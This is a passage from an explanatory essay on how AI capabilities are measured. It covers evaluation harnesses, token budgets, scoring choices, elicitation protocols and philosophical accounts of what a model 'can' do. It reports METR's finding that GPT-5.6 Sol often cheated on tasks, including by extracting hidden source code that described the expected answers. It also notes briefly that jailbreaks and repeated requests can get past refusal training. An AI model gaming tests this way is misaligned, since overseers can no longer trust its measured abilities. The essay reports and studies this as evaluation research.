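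ARC Prize still uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter separately measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed. For someone who wants to know the best Astra can do, the relevant figure is 99.9%.

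According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

The table also shows why evaluators can't test conditions one at a time and add up the gains. In the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points. In the Provider Adapter it adds less than one. (ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort did worse than no reasoning at all in the Standard harness.)

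### Money and tokens

Evaluators also limit how much a model may spend on each task. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures from a catalogue of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each attempt was limited to 300 dollars and 72 hours, and the model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

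With larger budgets and varied agent set-ups, Astra solved five conjectures in total. The number of attempts per conjecture also varied, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the five are not a benchmark score. It puts the cost of all attempts at over 220,000 dollars, compared with roughly 20,000 for the benchmark run.

The budget seems to have mattered. Every solution to the three extra conjectures cost more than 300 dollars, from 363 to 1,384. In the benchmark run, the software mistakenly priced Astra's work at another model's rates, about half the true ones, so an attempt could actually cost up to about 570 dollars. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run for 405 dollars, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result.

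Luck also mattered, since Astra solved two of the extra conjectures in only one of three attempts each. Even with larger budgets, Astra never solved 63 of the 68 conjectures. It completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of these, or 172 attempts in total. Some of these certainly have solutions, because people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

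The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used the same scaffold to test six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The token budgets count everything a model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The researchers ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run and needed only one to be correct.

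| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
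| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others to adjust for large differences in how much the budgets rose. TerminalBench's gain looks small, but its budget rose by only a little more than a third. The figures for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are rough because the spread around each average gain is almost as large as the gain.

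On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. Someone testing an exploit gets this feedback from the target system. A person who asks a chatbot an expert question usually has no answer key, so the smaller gain is closer to what they can expect.

Token budgets also change time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in its earlier horizon estimates because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable but understates what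 they can do.

### Scoring the same runs three ways

Changing how existing runs are scored can shift a result more than changing the prompt, tools or effort. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

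When METR counted these attempts as failures, which is its standard method, it estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours. The interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, at least 24 times the lowest estimate. By comparison, giving models 20 times as many tokens multiplied AISI's cybersecurity horizon by about seven.

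METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond others at the time, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe. It also thinks that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore change the measured horizon by changing how often the model cheats.

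### AISI's protocol for finding the best conditions

With so many things to vary, evaluators can easily miss a good combination or be misled by a lucky one. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist its researchers use. They first establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, where information from the test gets into the material used to develop the prompts.

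Researchers try prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, and scaffolds that let the model refine its answers over several steps. They may also generate many answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. The checklist covers finding and fixing egregious failures and making sure the model uses its tools properly. Researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

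AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Much of the search therefore has to be repeated for each new model. AISI also uses these experiments to work out what attackers with different skills, expertise and computing resources could achieve. In the definition, each kind of attacker has a different set $B$. For example, a well-funded group's set includes a multi-agent scaffold, but an amateur's might not.

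### Where the best score levels off

The best score a prompt can get seems to level off early on multiple-choice questions. In Aali and colleagues' study, prompt optimizers gained only 0.1 points on these questions over a request for step-by-step reasoning. A different optimizer can still find a little more, and GPT-4o's best score on MMLU-Pro rose from 71.1% to 73.2% when they tried another one. On a test of following detailed instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with step-by-step prompting and 78.8% with an optimized prompt.

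McFadyen and colleagues have an explicit rule for budgets. They compare the score $y$ at the largest budget tested, $c$, with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(c) - y(c/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is the current rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and a rate below 1 counts as levelling off. A model that goes from 48% to 50% when its budget doubles has a rate of 6.6, so it is still improving.

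By this rule, all six models level off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens but are still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking exercises are still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models level off earlier, while the newer ones mostly keep improving. A score near the top of the scale also can't rise much, so Astra's results with the Provider Adapter can't show whether more effort would help on harder games.

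Cyber-attack tasks are the clearest case of scores that keep rising with more tokens. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack, and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did level off on the 32-step attack, at a high score. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points on its cyber tasks. If gaining ten points takes ten times as many tokens, gaining the next ten takes ten times as many again, so an evaluator may run out of money while the score is still rising.

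AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast between two cybersecurity benchmarks. Spending more raised success on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, where the money typically paid for longer exploration and more commands. It did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark in which agents search security logs. The agents had often already missed the key field in the data, and they spent the extra money on further searches.

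A plateau in a model's score applies only to the conditions that produced it, as McFadyen and colleagues also warn. The score may start rising again with a different scaffold, so a plateau is weak evidence that the model can't do better.

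## Luck, copied answers and the requirement that the model be trying

A search for conditions that raise a model's score can also turn up successes that are no evidence of ability. UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks every token at random, is the extreme case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-50}$$

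A computer that had run UNIFORM a billion times a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have produced that answer yet, but the probability isn't zero. So if "can" only means that some possible run succeeds, UNIFORM can write out every proof in mathematics. But Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM.

### A lucky throw

The same problem comes up with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life and can't repeat it. Kenny concludes that the player lacks the ability. *Abilities and Success* treats cases like this as counterexamples to the inference that someone who did something was able to do it. It traces the appeal of that inference to two plausible principles, that past success implies past ability and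 that "cannot" seems to imply "will not".

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, separate two readings of "can". In their example, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her claim is true if it means that this can happen, but it isn't clearly true if it means that she is able to do it. They also reject the idea that luck is just success in abnormal circumstances. Susie could easily utter the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, though it would be a very odd thing for a small child to say. Similarly, a language model may almost never write a sonnet about drainage and still write one whenever somebody asks.

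In Kenny's second example, he can pick a card from a pack that is either red or black, but he can't pick a red one or a black one on request. If ability were just a possible success, this would make no sense, because any possible draw is a red card or a black card. A reliability threshold gives the right result. Suppose a model outputs "heads" in half its runs and "tails" in the other half, whatever the prompt. At a threshold of 80%, it can output one of the two words, but it can't output either one in particular.

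### Five hundred tries and a checker

The threshold applies to performance under given conditions, and the conditions include the number of attempts, which gives luck a way back in. Suppose a model gets a query right with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$ and $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

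$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 500$, this is about 99.3%. A scaffold that runs the model 500 times and passes on only a correct answer clears a 95% threshold, even though the model is wrong in 99 of every 100 runs.

For any $p$ above zero, enough tries will clear any threshold below 100%. UNIFORM would need about 460,000 tries to reach 99% on a sum with a one-token answer. An evaluator therefore has to cap the number of tries, or the threshold will exclude only tasks the model has no chance of getting right.

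The formula also holds only if the tries are independent. The most common sum of two two-digit numbers is 109, so a program that always outputs 109 is right for 1.1% of pairs, slightly better than the model above. Running it 500 times doesn't help, because it gives the same answer every time.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords each question instead of rerunning the same prompt. It defines latent maximum capability as the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one paraphrase, and reliable capability as the share it answers correctly under all of them. Latent maximum capability was substantially higher than accuracy with the original wording. Some of that gap could be luck. With four answer options and five paraphrases, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once on 76% of questions.

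Something also has to pick out the right answer among the 500, and it isn't obvious that the resulting ability belongs to the model. For addition it mostly doesn't, because a program that can check whether 57 is the sum of 23 and 34 can already do the task. But a proof checker such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid and can't find one itself. Neither the model nor the checker could do that job alone, so the ability belongs to the model with its scaffold.

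One rough way to divide the credit is to measure how far each part narrows down the possible answers. Picking one answer out of 100 takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits of information, while picking one ten-token string out of $10^{50}$ takes about 166 bits. If only one string is correct and the model produces it once in 100 tries, the model has supplied about 160 bits and the checker the rest. With UNIFORM, the checker supplies all 166. (Random tokens are a very low baseline, though. The program that always outputs 109 would also look good against it.)

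### Answers from the prompt, from training and from a scaffold

Some false successes come from copying an answer in the prompt, not from luck. Harding and Sharadin's example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows instructions will be right every time, but only because the prompt contains the answer. They also consider a prompt that tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question. A model that follows this prompt would be right about one time in eleven. In both cases the model isn't adding, even when its output happens to match the sum.

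The answers may also come from training. An expert who seems to recognise forged Ming vases may have memorised the labels of the vases in the test, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Both have happened with language models. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. They also cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google model. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". When the researchers tested BERT on examples where the rules gave wrong answers, its performance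 dropped.

A scaffold can also produce the answer itself. Suppose a program sends the query to a model, ignores the output and prints a calculator's result. If that program is in $B$, the definition counts every model as able to add, including UNIFORM.

### Three repairs

A reliability threshold, with one try per query, rules out UNIFORM and the darts player. It still allows the prompt that dictates 57, which works every time on its own query, and memorised answers, because a model that has memorised a test is very reliable on it.

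The existential definition already requires choosing one prompt before seeing the queries, which stops a prompt from succeeding by dictating a single answer. If the task is to add two two-digit numbers, an instruction to output 57 is right for only 38 of the 8,100 possible pairs, or less than 0.5%. But an evaluator who knows the task in advance could put all 8,100 sums in the prompt. At six tokens per sum, they would take up about 49,000 tokens, which many current models can accept. The model would then only have to find the right line.

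That suggests limiting how much information the prompt may contain. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. The sum of two two-digit numbers has 179 possible values, so storing all 8,100 answers separately takes about 61,000 bits, or at least 3,650 tokens. A limit of 500 tokens would exclude the table but allow a few solved examples. It would also exclude a long manual that a model legitimately needs, and allow a short description of how to add.

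The amount of information is also a poor guide to how much a prompt helps. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that take images and video as well as text. They broke ten complex tasks into steps and gave the models correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. On the reasoning-heavy steps, which they call cognitive, average accuracy rose from 41% without help to 72% with correct answers. The most useful earlier answer alone produced 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. Wrong answers also improved performance on the cognitive steps in 10 of the 12 models. A wrong answer may still show a model which steps the problem involves.

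Hu and colleagues conclude that the models could often do the reasoning and had failed at an earlier step. Supplying correct answers helped much less on spatial and temporal tasks, where 72% to 75% of the errors remained, so those failures look more like a lack of the ability in question. Supplying answers is a sensible way to find out which part of a task a model can do. But a model that has to be told what each die shows before it adds them up has shown only that it can add, not that it can read dice from a photograph. It seems better to treat the supplied answers as changing the task than as another way of prompting for the original one.

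The table shows what each repair does on its own.

| False success | Reliability threshold | One prompt for all queries | Limit on prompt information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM, one try | stops it | lets it through | lets it through |
| UNIFORM, 460,000 tries and a checker | lets it through | lets it through | lets it through |
| "Output 57" for the query 23 + 34 | lets it through | stops it | lets it through |
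| All 8,100 sums in the prompt | lets it through | lets it through | stops it |
| Memorised test answers | lets it through | lets it through | lets it through |
| Scaffold that prints a calculator's result | lets it through | lets it through | lets it through |

Even combined, the repairs fail to rule out three of the six cases. An evaluator could add a separate rule for each, by capping the number of tries, writing new test questions and leaving calculators out of $B$. Harding and Sharadin instead propose a single condition meant to cover all such cases.

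### What counts as trying

Their starting point is the conditional analysis of ability, a view with roots in Hume: a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. They combine it with the existential definition. A model can do a task if there are conditions under which, across the queries, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call this "trying" for short, and take no position on whether a model really tries to do anything. The condition can be written as

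$$\exists\, b \in B : \; P(\text{success} \mid \text{trying},\, b) \ge \tau$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The original definition divides successes by all outputs, while this one divides successful attempts by attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal about people by the philosopher Romy Jaster (2020), on which someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

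Harding and Sharadin judge explanations by what they predict. If a model is adding, then changing a number should change its output, and changing the wording should not. This gives a test with two parts:

- The output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding should output 58.
- The output stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still produce 57.

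The model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the first part, because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34. The model that outputs random numbers fails the second part, because its answer may change when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The evaluator can also test directly for copying by changing the instruction to "output 61" and checking whether the model's answer changes to 61.

A model can pass the test for trying and still be wrong. If it answers 47 to 23 + 34, 48 to 24 + 34, and 47 again when the first question is reworded, each answer is ten too low. The model still counts as trying, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording, as they should.

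In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model with the system prompt asked clarifying questions about as often when the request was complete as when the user's intent was missing. By the same test, it wasn't trying to work out whether a question was needed.

### The protocol on two-digit addition

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into an evaluation procedure. For addition, it would go like this:

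1. The evaluator defines the task as giving the sum of two two-digit numbers, and draws 100 pairs.
2. The evaluator chooses several sets of conditions, such as a prompt that only asks the question and one that adds three solved sums.
3. The model answers every pair under each set of conditions.
4. The evaluator applies a test of trying, written down in advance, to every output, and throws away the outputs that fail.
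5. The evaluator calculates the success rate among the remaining outputs. If it is high enough under any set of conditions, the model can add, and otherwise it can't.

In an invented example, a base model responds to the plain question with another question in 30 of the 100 cases and answers correctly in 63 of the other 70. Its success rate is 63% over all outputs but 90% over its attempts, so the two definitions give different verdicts at a threshold of 80%. If the prompt with solved sums gets it to try every time and it scores 90%, both definitions count it as able to add. For a model that can add, the verdicts differ only when no prompt in $B$ makes it try often enough.

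Discarding outputs where the model wasn't trying weakens the evidence. If only two attempts remain and both are right, the success rate is 100%, but a model that is right half the time would get both right one time in four. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. For example, a model might answer sums that need no carrying and change the subject for all the others. All its attempts could then be correct even if it were very bad at carrying.

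The test also has a problem with random errors, at least if the evaluator applies it literally. Suppose a model is right in 80% of runs and makes a different mistake each time it is wrong. Rewording the prompt after a mistake will usually produce another answer, so the evaluator discards the mistake for failing the second part of the test. With two rewordings, the evaluator keeps 64% of the correct answers and almost none of the mistakes, so the measured success rate is close to 100% instead of 80%. It would be better to look at the pattern of answers over many runs. Harding and Sharadin offer their test as only one way to apply the analysis, so this flaw doesn't count against the analysis itself.

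### What the distinction explains

Separating attempts from successes makes some common methods easier to understand. Harding and Sharadin suggest that including a few solved examples in the prompt works partly by getting the model to try the intended task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, makes the model more likely to succeed when it does try. Jailbreak researchers already use a similar distinction when they record whether a model makes a reasonable attempt at a harmful request separately from whether its instructions would work.

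The requirement that the model be trying also explains refusals. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of fine-tuning that favours outputs people prefer, to stop models from writing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF mostly leaves the ability intact and makes the model less likely to try. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo it, and jailbreaks get around it. On this view, a refusal is no evidence about whether the model could have done the task, so the protocol does not count it.

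### Objections from golf, candy and breathing

The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. In J. L. Austin's, a skilled golfer misses an easy shot. He tried and failed, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he had tried, but he was surely able to make the shot. This is only a minor problem for Harding and Sharadin, because they require reliable success, which is compatible with one miss, and because they are concerned with general abilities rather than a single shot.

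Keith Lehrer's counterexample is harder to answer. He imagines having a pathological aversion to red candy. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. The conditional is therefore true, even though he is unable to take the candy.

The equivalent for a language model would be RLHF that worked so perfectly that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech. It seems right that such a model can't write hate speech, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, since "trying" means so little in their account, but they accept it for the sake of argument. The protocol can't settle the matter either, because it would discard every output, leaving none to count.

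They reply by borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, who hold that a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing in question if she tried to do that action. The action she tries can differ from the one she is able to do. Someone who breathes strangely whenever he tries to breathe normally can still breathe normally, because he can try to work on a paper and would breathe normally while doing so. Taking the red candy isn't practically available to someone with a severe enough phobia, so he can't take it.

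Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's practical availability to a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as that action. A model with ordinary RLHF might refuse to write hate speech but agree to write dialogue for a bigoted character in a novel. Writing the dialogue is an available action that produces hate speech, so the model is able to write hate speech. After perfect RLHF, every action that would produce hate speech has a probability near zero, so the model is unable to write it.

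The amendment gives the right answer in both cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain practical availability without relying on the notion of ability, so their account is incomplete as a theory of ability. Defining availability by probability avoids this circularity but requires another cut-off. If a model agrees to a harmful request once in 10,000 runs, someone who can automatically repeat the request 50,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting it to agree at least once. Whether the action is "available" then depends on how many tries count, and the trying condition was supposed to make that question less important.

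### When the same behaviour has several explanations

The perturbation test can only rule out explanations that predict different outputs. A model with all 8,100 sums in its prompt answers 58 when 24 replaces 23, and 57 after a rewording, so it passes both parts of the test. To detect the copying, the evaluator has to suspect it and change one line of the table, for instance to 23 + 34 = 61. An answer of 61 would then show that the model was reading the table.

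Tools raise a similar question. If a scaffold prints the calculator's result whatever the model outputs, the model's output is irrelevant, and UNIFORM's output would fail the test. But a model that writes "CALC(23+34)" itself responds to the numbers and not to the wording, so it passes. The evaluator could replace the calculator with a faulty one and see whether the model repeats the wrong result. If it does, this shows only that the model relies on the tool for the arithmetic, which many people would accept in an assistant that always has the tool.

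Memorisation doesn't always count against a model. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence would be able to detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had stored all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers. It couldn't add three-digit numbers, so a claim that it could add in general would be false. Memorisation undermines a claim only if the claim covers queries on which memory and the ability would give different results.

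Suitable changes are hard to find for some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the text affects the result, so there may be none that the second part of the test can use. Nobody can say exactly how much an evaluator must reword a question before a model can no longer rely on having seen it. Evaluators can check for memorisation by giving the model part of a test item and seeing whether it completes the rest, but they can't be sure without access to the training data.

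Some explanations predict the same outputs under all conditions. Understanding a text and merely being sensitive to which words occur together may be an example. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no test of behaviour can separate such explanations, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

### The search is as large as before

The conditional analysis still requires only that *some* conditions make the model succeed. It removes false successes, but an evaluator would still have to search the same set of prompts, and the search would take more runs. With two changes to the numbers and two to the wording, each output takes five runs instead of one, so testing 100 pairs under two prompts takes 1,000 runs instead of 200.

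Mandelkern and colleagues' account of practical availability would narrow the search, because it takes into account what the agent knows. In their example, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. Even if button 7 is the winner and she can press it, it isn't clearly true that she can win the prize, because she doesn't know which button to press. Similarly, if someone on a falling plane asked who could turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie said she could because one of the buttons in front of her would do it, the crew would have reason to be angry.

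A user who doesn't know which prompt works can still type it, as she can type any string, but it would be misleading to tell her that she can get the result. Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't require anyone to know the prompt, which makes sense for a claim about the model and not about its users.

### Abilities that prompts miss

In all the cases so far, the definition overstates a model's abilities, but it can also understate them if the model has an ability that prompts don't bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found something like this in very small image generators. They trained the generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which weren't in the training set. To produce one, a generator had to treat colour and size as separate properties.

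At first, the generators tended to produce pictures that resembled one of the three kinds from training. Later in training, they produced small blue circles on request. Between these stages, the ordinary input still failed, but Park and colleagues could get small blue circles by changing the generator's internal state. They call such abilities hidden capabilities, and suggest that generative models in general acquire abilities before simple prompts can elicit them.

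For language models, that is still a hypothesis, since the experiments used toy generators and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It also concerns simple prompts. If an unusual prompt could have produced the small blue circle during that period, the ability would already count under the existential definition. If no prompt could, whether it counts depends on whether $B$ includes changes to the model's internal state. Including them brings back the problem of dictated answers, because a researcher who can change the internal state freely might write the answer into it. Park and colleagues' result is more convincing than that, because they used systematic changes and the combination was absent from the generators' training data.

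Results like this are a reason to define a capability as an internal computation, whether or not any prompt activates it. Anwar and colleagues sketch this as one possible conception. It would distinguish adding from looking up answers even when the outputs are identical. It would also mean that a model that never tries to write hate speech could still have the ability, which some people will see as an advantage and others as a mistake.

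Deciding what a part of the network computes is difficult. Any network that processes "23 + 34" has to represent both numbers somehow. A researcher who can choose any decoding method could therefore pick one that adds the numbers itself, and so "find" the sum in a network that never calculates it. A prompt or scaffold that solves the task for the model creates the same problem. Requiring a simple decoding method helps, but better evidence comes from changing the value that supposedly represents the sum and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

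That kind of evidence fits Harding and Sharadin's analysis well, because they allow internal evidence about what an output is directed at. It is less useful as a replacement definition, because someone who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot gets nothing from an addition circuit that no prompt activates. If a person has downloaded the model's weights, however, they can change its internal state directly, so an assessment of what they could do with the model should include such changes in $B$.

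## Why no list of capabilities is complete

Even if an evaluator could determine whether some prompt gets a model to do any given task, they couldn't list everything the model can do, because somebody has to name the tasks first. Tasks have no natural units, skills combine in too many ways to test, and a prompt can teach a model something it never learned in training.

### What counts as one task

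"Addition", "adding four-digit numbers" and "adding the prices on a Dutch invoice" can each count as one task. A model might add four-digit numbers perfectly and still fail on the invoice, because Dutch invoices write one thousand euros as 1.000,00, and a model that reads the full stop as a decimal point will be off by a factor of a thousand. It is unclear whether a complete list would need an entry for each country's invoices, or only entries for addition and for reading foreign number formats.

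One general entry can cover many tasks, so the number of tasks doesn't by itself rule out a complete list. The entry "adds whole numbers of up to twelve digits", for example, covers an enormous number of sums. But general entries have exceptions, and a complete list would have to include those too.

Harding and Sharadin point out that there can be several reasonable ways to test the same ability. Their vase expert could sort real vases from forgeries, or he could describe the features that tell them apart. He might do one well and the other badly, and the phrase "can detect forgeries" doesn't specify which is meant. They borrow a check from psychology, which is that tests of the same ability should agree with each other and tests of different abilities should be distinct. This helps, but the result depends on which models have been tested. If every existing model that can add four-digit numbers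 can also read Dutch invoices, the two will look like one ability until someone builds a model that can do only one of them.

Harding and Sharadin add that most capabilities have no benchmark, and some probably never will. To build a benchmark, people have to define success in advance, which is difficult for writing beautiful poetry or making a new scientific discovery. Nobody is likely to build one for organising a particular person's calendar. People usually guess at such abilities from scores on broader tests.

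In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) propose a unit called a capability slice, which is larger than a single question and smaller than a benchmark. The questions in a slice have the same kind of background information, task, solving operations and form of answer. For the invoice question, these would be a table in Dutch, arithmetic, reading and adding numbers, and an amount in euros. Slices are good for finding where a model goes wrong, but they depend on somebody's choice of categories. Ten values for each of the four features would give 10,000 slices, and questions that need several operations at once would add more.

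### Skills in combination

Suppose, though, that everyone agreed on 100 basic skills. Many real tasks need several together, such as reading a Dutch invoice, converting the currency, spotting a duplicate charge, checking it against a contract and writing a polite complaint. The number of ways to choose five skills from 100 is

$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96}{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

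At one cent per query and 20 queries per combination, testing every combination of skills would cost about 15 million dollars for one model with one prompt per query. If the order of the skills matters, there are 120 times as many combinations, or about nine billion.

Most of these tests would be unnecessary if success on the parts predicted success on the whole. The simplest way to predict the whole is to multiply the success rates of the parts. If a model does each of five steps correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in $0.95^5$ of cases, or about 77%. If having a capability means succeeding at least 80% of the time, the model has each of the five skills but not the combination. But the errors may not be independent, and a model that checks its work can do better.

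Li, Yuan and Xu found that testing skills in pairs can also mislead, though it takes fewer tests, since 100 skills make only 4,950 pairs. They broke down competition mathematics problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as keeping track of constraints, counting and comparing, and tested a model partway through its training. On several combinations of operations, the model did worse than the sum of the pairwise effects predicted.

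### A language from one book

In-context learning makes the list longer still, because a model can learn new tasks from material in its prompt. The best-known example involves Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using reference material in its prompt. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the material consists of a grammar book, 375 pairs of translated sentences and a word list. Google also used the test for Gemini 1.5, whose models could take the entire book in one prompt.

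The early results seemed to show a model learning a language from a linguist's description of it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped the model translate. They separated its translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in both characters and words.

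| Text in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for about 85% of its gain in translation into Kalamang and all of its gain into English. When Aycock and colleagues tidied the example sentences and kept the book's word-by-word notes on them, the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, within a point of the score with the whole book. They also found that scores closely followed the share of words in the test sentences that appeared in the prompt. This probably explains why the book's explanations helped at all, since they also mention many Kalamang words.

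They also doubted the original test because it used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and because the rater in Google's evaluation wasn't fluent in Kalamang and scored their own translations as well as the model's.

Later work mostly supports the finding about grammar. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), translations were slightly worse with excerpts from a short grammar of Manchu than with no grammar, and only a little better with excerpts from a longer one. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes research in which models had trouble finding the relevant rule in a grammar and struggled with complex rules. But *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls translations into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang "almost usable" when the prompt contains a dictionary and a full grammar.

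Testing a model on invented languages removes the doubt about what it saw of a real language in training. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) invented pairs of formal languages and put the complete rules for translating between them in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences got longer. The models' most common errors were picking the wrong word from the target vocabulary, making up new words and leaving words untranslated.

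### Manuals and written skills

In 2026, people routinely give models manuals called "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with templates or small programs, that the scaffold lets a model consult while it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections. Under the existential definition, any of them could add a capability to the list for any model that can follow it.

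The same study tested whether skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 pairings of a model and a scaffold. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that are rare in training data, as one would expect if the models were learning something from the skills.

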